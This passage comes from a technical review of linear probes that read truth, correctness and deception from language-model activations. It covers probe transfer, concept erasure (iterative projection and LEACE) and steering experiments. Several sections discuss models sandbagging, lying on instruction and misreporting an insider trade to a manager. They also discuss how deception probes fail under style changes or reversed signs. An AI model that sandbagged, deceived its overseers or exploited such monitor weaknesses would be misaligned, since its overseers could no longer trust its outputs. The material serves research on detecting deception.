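| The other two only | 0.50 | 0.998 |
| All three | 0.95 | 0.998 |

Only the middle row clearly distinguishes the two cases. Azizian and colleagues' result on tasks left out of training belongs in that row, while the joint probe from *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* belongs in the bottom row. A good score for a jointly trained probe therefore shows that one direction can work in all the domains, but not that the model has a common axis.

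Training one probe on all domains together also helps test whether they share a correctness axis. If they do, the AUROC should stay at 0.998. If each of *k* domains has its own direction of equal strength, the d-prime of their sum is 4/√*k*, so ten domains would reduce the AUROC to 0.81. But real activations may barely vary along the trivia direction when the model is doing arithmetic, in which case including that direction in the sum would add almost no noise to the arithmetic scores. A joint probe with no loss in AUROC is therefore some evidence for a shared axis, but it doesn't rule out separate directions.

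#### A case where leaving the target out still worked

Some probes pass such tests. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained one set of probes only on TruthfulQA, a dataset of common misconceptions, and another set on several datasets, excluding the one used for testing. The table gives average AUROCs on science questions, commonsense questions and factual claims.

| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA only | Trained on several datasets, target left out |
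|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.66 | 0.91 |

Cho and colleagues attribute the improvement to a better orientation of the probe, since each dataset alone already contained a readable signal. The training set also matters, because a probe trained only on TruthfulQA may have learned to favour unpopular answers. This could make it perform worse on ordinary questions, as Mistral's score of 0.39 suggests. Adding other datasets would remove this shortcut.

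This is better evidence of sharing than a joint probe that has seen every domain, and it contradicts the general pattern that Azizian and colleagues found. One possible reason is that Cho and colleagues gave the models right and wrong answers to read, whereas Azizian and colleagues graded answers the models had written. A model may recognise a supplied falsehood more easily than its own mistake. The tasks also differ, since the three test sets in the table include no mathematics. Researchers could separate these explanations by running the same test on supplied and self-written answers, using one model and one set of questions.

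### Similarity as a correlation between scores

The ordinary cosine between two probes can be a poor guide to transfer. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* replaces it with a measure called Mahalanobis cosine similarity. For probes with weights w_A and w_B, it is

(w_A·Σw_B) / √((w_A·Σw_A) × (w_B·Σw_B))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of all the test activations. Probe A comes from another domain and probe B from the test domain. Across pairs of datasets, a straight line based on this similarity accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in probe A's AUROC on the test domain. The ordinary cosine accounted for 56 per cent.

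The Mahalanobis cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Probe A gives each activation h the score w_A·h. The variance of these scores over the test data is w_A·Σw_A, and their covariance with probe B's scores is w_A·Σw_B. The formula divides this covariance by the product of the standard deviations of the two probes' scores, which is the definition of correlation.

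The ordinary cosine does worse because the study's activations have 8,192 coordinates but vary mainly along fewer than 100 directions. Two probes can differ greatly in the thousands of remaining directions, which lowers their cosine but hardly changes their scores. For example, the cosine between the definitional and empirical probes was near zero, even though transfer between them was almost perfect. Low cosines like those in Azizian and colleagues are therefore weak evidence of separate signals. This doesn't affect their finding that probes failed on tasks left out of training, which doesn't depend on cosines.

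#### How much the 98 per cent explains

Much of the close fit follows from the definitions. Probe B separates the classes in the test domain almost perfectly, so its scores are nearly a copy of the labels. Probe A's correlation with probe B is therefore close to its correlation with the labels, which is another measure of how well probe A works.

With equal numbers of positive and negative cases and normal scores of equal spread, a score with a given d-prime has the following correlation with the labels:

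r = d′ / √(d′² + 4)

Correlations of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 correspond to AUROCs of 0.50, 0.64, 0.79 and 0.95 respectively, which is close to a straight line. This calculation accounts for much of the linear relationship, though the study leaves a theory of it to future work. The relationship also held in the study's simulations on artificial data, which involved no language model, with an R² of at least 0.957.

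The measure also can't be used to predict transfer to an unlabelled domain, because computing it requires probe B, which needs labels from that domain. With those labels, a researcher could measure probe A's AUROC directly.

A high similarity doesn't show that two probes share an axis. Let r_A and r_B be the correlations of the two scores with the labels, and let ρ be their within-class correlation. Under the same assumptions,

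similarity = r_A × r_B + ρ × √((1 − r_A²) × (1 − r_B²))

If both probes have an AUROC of 0.99 on the test data, r_A and r_B are both about 0.85. Their similarity is then 0.73 even if their scores have nothing in common beyond the labels (ρ = 0). Only the second term helps distinguish a shared axis from independent cues, and researchers could isolate it by using the covariance within each class instead of that of all the data.

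### Reversed scores and the choice of components

Probes with nearly orthogonal directions can still rank each other's data backwards. Cho and colleagues found that probes trained on TruthfulQA had AUROCs between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, a dataset of questions with genuine and invented answers, while probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. The absolute cosine between the two directions was 0.08, which the researchers describe as essentially orthogonal.

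If the noise were equal in all directions, orthogonality alone would give an AUROC near 0.5. An AUROC of 0.18 means that the first probe's scores were strongly related to the labels, but with the wrong sign. Since the HaluEval probe follows those labels almost perfectly, the two probes' scores must have been negatively correlated on that dataset, which the ordinary cosine did not show. Cho and colleagues excluded HaluEval from their transfer averages because its format is so different, which makes those averages higher than they would be with it included.

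Similar reversals occur in deception detection. In five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, probes trained on role-played deception had AUROCs between 0.16 and 0.27 on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately answers badly. Flipping the sign of the scores would make them useful, but labelled examples of sandbagging are needed to discover that the sign is wrong. The role-play data are free-form dialogues and the sandbagging data are multiple-choice answers, so a cue related to format could cause the reversal.

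Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, asked whether a better choice of coordinates could prevent such failures. They trained probes on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on sandbagging and on two insider-trading datasets, one in which the model reports to its manager after an illegal trade and one in which it answers a direct question about the trade. At layer 15, the ordinary probe had AUROCs of 0.61 on sandbagging, 0.71 on the reports and 0.87 on the direct answers. Llama-3.1-8B was also among the models with reversed scores on sandbagging, but those scores came from about a quarter of the way through its layers, so the sign of the result may depend on depth, as with negation.

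The researchers then described each activation by its 100 largest principal components, the directions along which the role-play activations varied most. They added components one at a time, always choosing the one that most improved AUROC on the new dataset, but still fit the probe's weights only on the role-play data. With 8 to 15 components on average, AUROC rose to 0.83 on sandbagging and 0.93 on the reports, close to the performance of probes trained directly on those datasets.

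Yoo and Skapars conclude that a small transferable subspace exists, but their search used labels from the target, which could produce transfer where nothing is shared. Suppose the target's classes differ slightly along each of 100 independent components, with a d-prime of 0.3 for each. Suppose also that the role-play probe's weights are all the same size, but half have the wrong sign for the target. The full probe then performs at chance, with an AUROC of 0.50. Keeping only the 50 components with the right sign gives a d-prime of 0.3 × √50, or 2.1, and an AUROC of 0.93. Testing on held-out target data, as Yoo and Skapars did, would not reveal the problem, because the same components would have the right sign there.

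Another of their results suggests that signs do matter. When they chose the components that a target-trained probe relied on most but took the weights from the role-play data, the AUROC on sandbagging fell below 0.5. Some components must therefore have separated honest from deceptive responses in opposite directions in the two datasets.

Choosing components without target labels is a fairer test. A language model read the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values on each component, described the contrast, and rated how likely it was to apply elsewhere. Restricting the probe to the 19 components with the top rating raised its AUROC from 0.71 to 0.88 on the insider-trading reports, but only from 0.61 to 0.66 on sandbagging. The gain on the reports is evidence that the original probe mixed cues that transfer with cues that don't. The 19 components could still be parts of one axis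 or 19 separate cues.

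## Removing directions and counting what remains

Researchers can remove a probe's direction from the activations, train a new probe, and repeat until the new probe fails. The number of removals depends on how they choose each direction and on the pattern of noise in the activations, so it can be one when there are a hundred independent cues and three when there is a single signal. Some researchers have nevertheless treated it as the number of directions a model uses, because one removal should be enough if the model has a single correctness axis, while new probes might succeed after the first removal, and perhaps after many more, if the original probe combined many cues.

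### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced the usual method for removing directions repeatedly. For a two-class label it has four steps:

1. Fit a linear probe to labelled activations and scale its weight vector to length one. Call the result w.
2. Replace every activation h with h − (w·h)w, which makes its projection onto w zero.
3. Fit a new probe to the edited activations.
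4. Repeat until no new probe beats always guessing the more common label.

Step 2 projects the activations onto the probe's null space, which is the set of vectors that have a dot product of zero with its weights. Each round removes one dimension. Each new direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones, because the edited activations no longer vary along those.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on the vectors of the 7,500 most male-leaning words, the 7,500 most female-leaning words and 7,500 neutral ones. At first, a linear classifier could separate the male and female words perfectly, but after 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3 per cent. They concluded that gender in word vectors is "spanned by dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions".

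The word selection makes this conclusion doubtful. Each word's gender score was the projection of its vector onto the difference between "he" and "she", so that direction separates the two groups perfectly. Other directions also separate them to some extent, because the coordinates of word vectors are correlated and words that score high in one direction tend to score high in related ones. The method could therefore keep finding such directions for many rounds even though a single projection had determined the labels.

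*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to deception. The researchers had six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters write arguments for right and wrong answers to exam questions, then trained probes to tell the honest arguments from the deceptive ones. They concluded that about 20 directions encode deception in Qwen 3B and nearly 100 in DeepSeek 7B and Qwen 14B, based on the number of rounds it took to bring accuracy down to chance. The larger models also have longer activation vectors, which give later probes more correlated coordinates to use, so their higher counts need not mean that they have more representations of deception.

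### Why one edit can erase a two-class label

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear probes can do no better than a constant prediction if and only if all the classes have the same average activation. This makes repeated removal unnecessary. The theorem covers every convex loss, including the one logistic regression minimises. A loss is convex if replacing several predictions with their average never increases the average loss.

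One half of the proof follows almost directly from that definition. A linear probe's average score for a class equals its score for the class's average activation. If the classes have the same average activation, they also have the same average score. Replacing every score with that shared average gives a constant prediction and can't increase the loss.

For the other half, suppose the averages differ by δ = μ₊ − μ₋. Start from the best constant prediction and give the probe a small weight vector εδ. If r is the share of positive cases, the logistic loss falls at first by about

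ε × r(1 − r) × ‖δ‖²

This is above zero whenever δ is, so a constant prediction can't be the best.

To erase a two-class label, it is therefore enough to make two averages equal. The LEACE method (least-squares concept erasure) does this while changing the activations as little as possible, measured by the mean squared distance. With two classes, its formula reduces to

edited h = h − [v·(h − μ) / (v·δ)] × δ, where v = Σ⁻¹δ

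Here μ is the mean of all activations and Σ is their covariance matrix. The edit measures how far an activation lies along Fisher's discriminant direction, v, then subtracts the corresponding multiple of the mean difference. The edit is rank-one because it changes every activation by a multiple of the same vector.

A simpler edit uses v = δ, which removes each activation's projection onto the mean difference. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) tried this on the gendered word vectors in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. One projection removed the linear gender information, whereas the iterative method took 10 to 15. The researchers attribute the difference to the iterative method's classifiers, whose boundaries depend on the cases closest to them. Removing such a classifier's direction can leave a large gap between the class averages. Adding random projections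 to their own method reproduced the iterative method's other effects on the word vectors, so many of the later iterative rounds may have removed little that was specific to gender.

With k classes, LEACE removes at most k − 1 dimensions. Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech labels from the language model BERT by removing 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of iterative projection removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the labels better than by always guessing the most common one. Neither number measures how many features BERT has for parts of speech. The 17 comes from the number of labels, and the 360 comes from how many rounds the researchers ran and how many directions each round removed.

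The extra removals can also change conclusions about how a model works. When the researchers erased part of speech from one layer at a time, LEACE harmed BERT's predictions most at layer 11, while iterative projection harmed them most at layer 6, probably because it also removes other information. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) found that a probe gave weight to other features even in a setting designed to favour learning only the target concept.

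Edits that remove the same linear information can damage a model by different amounts. Erasing part of speech at every layer of LLaMA 7B with LEACE raised prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Another method, which like LEACE equalises the class averages but ignores correlations between coordinates, raised it to 3.24. Removing random subspaces of the same size left the loss at 0.69.

### Four small cases

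The hundred independent cues described earlier each have a d-prime of 0.2. Right answers average 0.1 on every cue and wrong answers average −0.1, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. The mean difference is therefore 0.2 on every cue, so removing an activation's projection onto it subtracts the activation's average cue value from each cue. That average is typically 0.1 for right answers and −0.1 for wrong ones, so after the removal every cue averages zero in both classes. The best linear probe's AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.50 after one removal, as it would for a single axis with a d-prime of 2.

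The two-coordinate example used earlier to compare probe directions shows the opposite case. Right answers average (1, 0), wrong answers average (−1, 0), and the noise in the two coordinates has a correlation of 0.8. A probe along the discriminant direction, (0.78, −0.62), has an AUROC of 0.99. Removing that direction leaves only the perpendicular direction, (0.62, 0.78), where the class averages are 0.62 and −0.62 and the standard deviation is 1.33. A second probe along this direction therefore has a d-prime of 0.94 and an AUROC of 0.75. Iterative projection needs two rounds to remove this one signal, and because the activation has only two coordinates, the second round leaves nothing of it.

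In this example, LEACE replaces each activation (x, y) with (0.8y, y). The new first coordinate is what we would predict from the second without knowing whether the answer is right. The wrong answer at (0.5, 1.5) moves to (1.2, 1.5), and both classes now average (0, 0).

The noise is uncorrelated across its principal directions. If each round of iterative projection removes the exact discriminant direction, the number of rounds needed to remove the signal equals the number of different noise variances among the principal directions along which the class means differ. For example, suppose one signal separates the class means by 2 along each of three principal directions, whose noise variances are 1, 4 and 16. Removing it takes three rounds, and the successive probes have AUROCs of 0.95, 0.73 and 0.60.

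| Source of the separation | Noise | Rounds of iterative projection | Rounds using the mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One axis | Equal in all directions | 1 | 1 |
| A hundred independent cues | Equal in all directions | 1 | 1 |
| One signal in two coordinates | Correlation of 0.8 | 2 | 1 |
| One signal across three principal directions | Variances of 1, 4 and 16 | 3 | 1 |

The variance of a language model's activations differs across thousands of directions, so even dozens of rounds of removal don't imply dozens of signals. Real probes don't find the exact discriminant direction, and sampling error or a penalty on large weights can also change the number of rounds.

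### What linear erasure leaves behind

An edit that erases a label from one set of activations may fail on another. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a logistic regression fitted to the same data as the LEACE edit will have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. That result is guaranteed, so it is not evidence that the edit works on new data.

The error in an estimated direction can be large. Suppose the true d-prime is 2, and a researcher estimates the mean difference between the classes from 400 examples, with equal, independent noise in each of 4,096 coordinates. The estimated direction has a cosine of only about 0.3 with the true one. Removing it makes the two class averages identical in those 400 examples but reduces the true d-prime only from 2 to 1.91. A probe trained on plenty of new data could still have an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.92 before the removal.

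Right and wrong answers can also have equal average scores over a whole dataset but differ within parts of it. If right answers score higher than wrong ones on trivia and lower by the same amount on arithmetic, the overall averages can be equal even though a linear probe would work well within either subject. He and colleagues tested LEACE with four image models and 85 pairs of labels for photographs of faces. After erasing one label across the dataset, they could still detect it among images that shared the other label, with all four models.

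He and colleagues also prove that this problem can be unavoidable. Suppose a model gets 80 per cent of city questions right and 40 per cent of birth-year questions. Even if right and wrong answers had the same average within each topic, the right answers overall would average closer to the city questions than the wrong answers would, because a larger share of them are about cities. The overall averages could also match only if the two topics had the same average, which would erase the linear information about topic, so an edit that preserves this information can't remove the linear information about correctness both overall and within each topic.

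The theorem also doesn't guarantee that every linear score ranks cases at chance. Suppose every right answer scores 0, while 90 per cent of wrong answers score −1 and the other 10 per cent score 9. Both classes average 0, but the AUROC is 0.90, and a threshold at −0.5 classifies 95 per cent of a balanced dataset correctly. Logistic regression wouldn't find this score, because the few wrong answers at 9 would add too much to its loss.

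Non-linear classifiers can recover even more. After 35 rounds of iterative projection on the gendered word vectors, a small neural network could still identify gender with 85 per cent accuracy.

### Removing truth directions in stages

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* uses erasure to look for directions that work across different numbers of domains. The researchers acknowledge that iterative projection is a poor way to erase a concept, but they use it to find several directions at right angles to one another, each of which separates the classes well.

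In the first stage, they trained a probe on all the domains together, removed its direction and repeated this until they had five directions. All five worked well across the domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on reports of insider trading. They then removed directions trained on smaller groups of domains, such as definitional, empirical and fictional truth. The main text lists 14 removals up to this point, while the appendix mentions 21 in one place and lists 22 in another.

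In the second stage, they trained and removed four directions for each domain separately. Most of these directions had high accuracy in their own domain but were close to chance in the others. The researchers think these results support their hypothesis that both kinds of direction coexist.

The five general directions could all come from one signal, because correlated noise can make the same signal readable along several directions. Tripling the distance between the class averages in the two-coordinate example would give the second probe an AUROC of 0.98, still with only one signal. Both probes would work in every domain if the signal and the noise had the same pattern in each. The first direction could also be a sum of separate directions, like the joint probe discussed earlier.

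The domain-specific directions are better evidence that the domains differ. Some linear information about the labels remained in each domain after the earlier removals, and it didn't transfer between domains. This information may or may not concern truth. A direction that works only for statements about fiction could detect wording that is more common in that dataset's false statements.

Wording could also explain some of the directions that several domains share. The researchers had a language model write false definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements by negating true ones, sometimes with "not". A direction that detected "not" would help classify all four types but not sycophantic lies. To rule this out, the study would need to train a classifier on wording alone and test it at each stage.

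#### Erasing one type of truth

In a separate experiment, the researchers used LEACE to erase the labels for one type of truth, then trained new probes on every domain. Probes for the erased type fell to chance, as the theorem requires. Probes for the other types still worked almost perfectly on their own data, but some no longer transferred to certain other domains, and which transfers failed depended on the erased type.

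This result shows that the mean difference doesn't have the same direction in every domain. If it did, erasing it for one domain would have erased it for all of them. The domains could still share a strong axis in addition to cues specific to each one.

Suppose two domains share an axis with a d-prime of 4, and each has its own cue with a d-prime of 3. With independent noise, a probe in either domain can reach a combined d-prime of 5. In coordinates for the shared axis, the first domain's cue and the second domain's cue, the mean difference is (4, 3, 0) in the first domain and (4, 0, 3) in the second. Erasing the first domain's label removes the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0), which mixes the shared axis with that domain's cue. The second domain's mean difference becomes (1.44, −1.92, 3). A new probe in the second domain still has a d-prime of 3.8 and an AUROC of 0.997, even though most of that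 domain's original separation came from the shared axis.

The researchers also estimated how widely the domains share directions by fitting a statistical model to all the transfer and erasure results. The fit gave the most weight to directions shared by three to six domains. However, the researchers assumed that erasing one domain removes every direction it shares with any other. With a two-class label, LEACE removes only one direction, which may be a mixture of several. The experiment is good evidence that the domains don't all have the same mean difference, but it doesn't show how many separate truth variables the language model has.

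### How many components a deception probe needs

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Sachin Kumar, 2026) tested deception probes on four Gemma 3 models (1 to 27 billion parameters) and rejected the idea that the probes detect a single direction. The labels mark deception, not whether the answers are correct. In the main dataset, a system prompt told the model either to answer factual questions honestly or to give false answers. The probe read the activation at the last token of the response. On ordinary test data, the probe's AUROC was at least 0.998 for every model.

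Kumar's case against a single direction rests partly on probes restricted to k dimensions. According to a summary of the study by Papernotes (2026), k is the number of leading principal components that the classifier receives. With k = 1, the AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.80, and from k = 5 it was above 0.90 for all four models. The full probe also scores an activation along one direction, but it is almost perfect because that direction is not limited to the first principal component.

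| Number of leading components, k | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

PCA ranks directions by variance, whatever its cause, so the row for k = 1 gives the AUROC of a direction that may have little to do with deception. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, for example, true and false statements were mixed along the highest-variance directions, although linear probes separated them well.

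A single axis can produce the same rise in AUROC. Suppose honest and deceptive responses differ along one axis with a d-prime of 4 and a within-class variance of 1. The gap between the classes brings the total variance along the axis to 5. If topic, length, format and grammar each vary along a separate direction with a variance of more than 5, the deception axis is the fifth principal component. The AUROC is then 0.50 for k = 1 to 4 and 0.998 for k = 5. If the axis lay at an angle to the principal components, the AUROC would rise gradually, as it does in the table.

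Partial least squares avoids part of this problem by choosing components according to their covariance with the labels. With two classes, the first component is the difference between the class means. Cho and colleagues used this method to count the dimensions useful for classifying answers as correct. That number isn't a count of features either, because when noise is equal in all directions, one component is enough to combine a hundred independent cues.

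A similar problem affects *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), which compares a full linear probe with a single truth axis in small language models. The full probe's advantage grew with the number of facts a model could not produce. The paper concludes that the dimensionality of truth depends on what the model knows. But the full probe is also one direction, so its advantage shows only that the chosen axis was not the best one for those facts.

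#### Are the features distributed and weak?

Kumar also ran a permutation test with shuffled labels and found no significant linear subspace within any one type of deception. From this and the results for k, Kumar concludes that the signal comes from "distributed sub-threshold features", meaning many dimensions that are each too weak to pass the test.

The evidence doesn't establish that the direction is a sum of many weak features. The near-perfect probe shows that at least one direction separates the classes, whatever the permutation test showed about principal components. A test can miss a direction that accounts for little of the total variance, or it may have too little data to detect it, but neither possibility implies such a sum. Showing that would require comparing separate readouts of deception within each class, as for correctness.

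Deception probes also failed to transfer between types of deception, and Kumar checked whether the choice of layer was responsible. For the 12B and 27B models, retraining the probe at the layer that worked best for the new type did not help, so the choice of layer was probably not the cause. The probe could still have mixed a shared signal with cues specific to its training data.

The tests with different writing styles suggest that the original probe relied on such cues. Kumar had the models respond in eight styles, including pirate speech, slang and sarcasm. The original probe's average AUROC fell to 0.76 for the 4B model and 0.49 for the 27B model. Kumar then trained new probes on ordinary responses and four of the styles, and these reached average AUROCs of 0.979 and 0.983 on the other four.

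This recovery is evidence of something shared across styles, because the test styles were not in the training data. Each new probe still scores responses along one direction, so a single direction can work in styles the probe was not trained on. The recovery is also evidence against a limit due to model size. Kumar concludes that the larger model's worse results came from the narrow training data.

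The styles may have the instruction to lie in common. Papernotes reports that between 29 and 41 per cent of the responses labelled deceptive may not have been deceptive, since the models sometimes answered correctly despite the instruction. A probe that perfectly detected false answers but could not tell those correct answers from honest ones would have an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.86. To reach an AUROC of 0.998, a probe must also separate correct answers given under an instruction to lie from those given under an instruction to be honest.

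## Experiments that change activations or train small models

Probes can show that an activation contains information about correctness, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model does, researchers change activations while it runs and see whether its output changes. They have found directions that predict correctness very well, but changing activations along them does not improve answers. Other researchers have trained small models from scratch to see how a truth direction forms.

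### Reading directions and moving directions

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, distinguish two directions that can belong to the same label. They use pairs of sentences in which one is true and the other false. The reading direction n gives the two activations in each pair scores of opposite sign. The moving direction t leads from one activation to the other:

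x⁺ = x⁻ + αt

Here x⁺ and x⁻ are the two activations, and α is a number that can differ between pairs.

The two directions are the same if every other feature lies at right angles to t, but otherwise they can differ. Suppose an activation is a·t + b·f, where a is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and b measures how formal the wording is. Let t be (1, 0) and f be (0.5, 0.87), 60 degrees from t. The score along t is a + 0.5b, so it changes with formality. The direction n = (0.87, −0.5) is perpendicular to f, so the score along n is 0.87a however formal the wording is. This makes n the best direction for reading truth, and it lies 30 degrees from t.

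Adding 2t to a false statement's activation gives the activation of its true partner. Adding enough of n to change the score by the same amount raises a by 2 as well, but also lowers b by 1. This second activation represents a "truer" statement in less formal wording, and either change could affect the model's output.

Removing the reading direction can leave truth information in the activation. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the removal changes the activation to (0.5a + b)f, which still depends on truth. If the output hardly changes, the model may not be using truth information, or it may be using the information that remains.

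Sentence pairs make it possible to estimate both directions. In the example, adding the two activations of a pair gives 2bf, so n is the direction along which these sums don't vary. Subtracting them gives 2t or −2t. The difference of means over the whole dataset also points along t if formality is unrelated to truth. But if b averages 0.5 for true statements and −0.5 for false ones, the difference of means is 2t + f, and steering with it makes statements more formal as well as truer.

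Real contrast pairs often differ in several features. Schouten and Bloem ran the unsupervised search of Burns and colleagues on nine datasets, from 30 random starting points each. For sentences about cities, probes at the answer token were 99 per cent accurate from every starting point. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy averaged 71 per cent, with a standard deviation of 14 points. They attribute such unreliability to datasets whose pairs don't isolate a single feature. A steering vector computed from those pairs would also mix features.

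### Steering, ablation and their controls

Steering adds a multiple of a direction d to an activation h, giving h + αd. Ablation removes the activation's projection onto d, as each round of iterative nullspace projection does.

Steering tests whether changing activations along the direction is enough to change the output, while ablation tests whether the output depends on the direction. The results can differ. If a model stores the same variable in two places, steering in either place may change the output, but ablating only one may have little effect.

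In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) used both methods on disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI". In three models, adding a direction made disclaimers more common and removing it made them less common. A random direction of the same size had little effect.

The random-vector control rules out the possibility that any push of this size would have had the same effect, but it is easy to pass. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with any given direction. If the model reads a variable along one direction, a random vector typically changes that variable less than 2 per cent as much as an equally long vector along that direction. A stricter control is a difference of means for an unrelated label or for shuffled labels, scaled to the same length, because such a vector lies where activations vary.

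Steering can also damage the model. Many studies measure the log-probability of a right answer minus that of a wrong one. If steering makes the model less certain about everything, this difference shrinks towards zero, and a model that usually favours right answers will look less truthful. A damaged model may also make fewer false statements because it makes fewer clear statements overall. Researchers can check for damage by measuring fluency and performance on tasks unrelated to truth at the same steering strength.

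Even a successful, well-controlled steering experiment doesn't show that the model has a single correctness axis. Steering along a difference of means that combines a hundred weak cues shifts all of them at once, and their small effects on the output can add up to as large an effect as one axis would have. A better test would steer along a direction trained on trivia, then apply a probe trained on arithmetic several layers later. If trivia and arithmetic correctness share an internal variable, the arithmetic probe's score should change by more than the added vector alone would change it.

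### Changing a model's verdict on a statement

In their 2023 experiments, Marks and Tegmark first looked for the activations that affect whether LLaMA-2-13B labels a statement true or false. Their prompt contained two statements about cities, each labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada." for the model to label. They also ran the prompt with Toronto instead of Chicago, which makes the statement true. They then copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one at a time, and measured how much each copy changed log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE).

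Three groups of activations had a large effect. The first was at the city's name and probably represented the city. The second was at the statement's final word and full stop, and Marks and Tegmark proposed that it stored the statement's truth. The third was at the end of the prompt, where the model's answer was already readable as words such as "true".

Copying a whole activation transfers everything in it, so this experiment finds a location but not a direction. A second experiment changed the activations at that location along the probes' directions, which made the model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. The difference of means had a greater effect than the other probes, although it was about as accurate, which fits the distinction between reading a projection and moving an activation along a direction.

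These results are good evidence that the direction affects whether the model judges a given statement to be true. They don't show that shifting activations along it would help the model answer a question correctly. To answer correctly, a model has to retrieve a particular fact, and a signal that means only "true" doesn't contain that fact.

### General and domain-specific directions

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tested steering on factual questions, using the directions from its staged removals. The researchers paired the correct answer to each of 1,024 questions with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They then added each direction to the output of the feed-forward step at layer 15 of Llama-8B and measured

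log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

The 14 domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small. If the model initially gave the correct answer twice the probability of the wrong one, a change of 0.05 would raise that ratio from 2 to 2.10, and a change of −0.07 would lower it to 1.86. The researchers acknowledge that steering adjusted the model's confidence but did not reliably change its answers.

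The effects grew with the model's initial confidence in the correct answer. On the 10% of questions where the model most strongly favoured the correct answer, domain-specific directions added about 0.10 and the general direction subtracted about 0.11. Where the model initially favoured the wrong answer, steering did almost nothing. The helpful directions lowered the probability of the wrong answer and left that of the correct answer unchanged.

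The harm from the general direction is the weaker finding, because damage to the model alone would produce the same pattern. Anything that makes the model less certain reduces the difference most on questions where it is largest. The main experiment doesn't test a random direction of the same size, which would help separate the two explanations. Damage is a less likely explanation for the gains from domain-specific directions, since it would usually reduce the difference.

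The researchers suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, and the test covered only factual questions. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one, which supports this explanation.

The researchers also suggest that universal directions might be sums of domain-specific ones, with only the domain-specific ones affecting the output. The general direction in this experiment can't be such a sum, because they removed it before looking for the domain-specific directions. It is therefore at right angles to all 14, and no weighted sum of them can equal it. Their suggestion could still apply to the domain-specific directions as they were before the removal.

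### Steering a search for the right answer

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, tested whether correctness directions can improve reasoning. They trained a 3-million-parameter model to play a game in which the player must combine six numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target between 100 and 999. The model writes out each step, can backtrack to an earlier state, and ends with an expression that should equal the target.

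In this game, a state is labeled reachable if some sequence of further operations leads to the target, and a finished attempt is labeled correct if its final expression equals the target. With the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, multiplying 10 by 50 is a good first step, because 500 − 75 = 425. Multiplying 6 by 75 also works, because 450 − 3 × 10 + 50/10 = 425, but the paper wrongly presents it as a dead end. The error may be only in the illustration, since the study describes its reachability labels as exact.

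From early in the attempt, linear probes predicted better than chance whether the final answer would be correct, and their AUROC rose to about 0.94 by the end. The late figure is less impressive because the model has written most of its solution by then, and the probes may be detecting a correct solution that is already in the text.

The researchers built steering vectors in three ways: from a probe's weights, from the difference of means, and by gradient descent to make correct final expressions more likely. They steered the model's attention heads, the parallel units in each attention layer, because directions there changed least from one solution step to the next. The table gives some results on 256 problems, each attempted with and without steering.

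| Steering vector | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe weights, all 22 attention heads | 3 | 7 |
| Difference of means | 5 | 4 |
| Gradient descent | 5 | 3 |

All of these differences could be due to chance. If steering were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 3 would occur 73 per cent of the time. But the sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit. For the gradient-descent vector, the 95 per cent interval for the change in accuracy runs from about −1.4 to 2.9 percentage points.

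Nwadike and colleagues also varied the layer, the part of the model, the steering strength and the number of interventions. No choice consistently improved the answers, and steering at more points mostly made them worse. The vectors did change how long the model's solutions were, how often it backtracked and whether its final expression was readable.

A variable that tracks whether a solution is going well might be of little use for choosing the next step, because it could mark a state as a dead end without indicating which numbers to combine instead. If the model uses the variable at all, it probably uses it to determine when to backtrack. Raising the variable should then make the model persist in dead ends, and lowering it should make the model abandon good positions. Counting backtracks separately for reachable and unreachable states would test this more directly than counting right answers.

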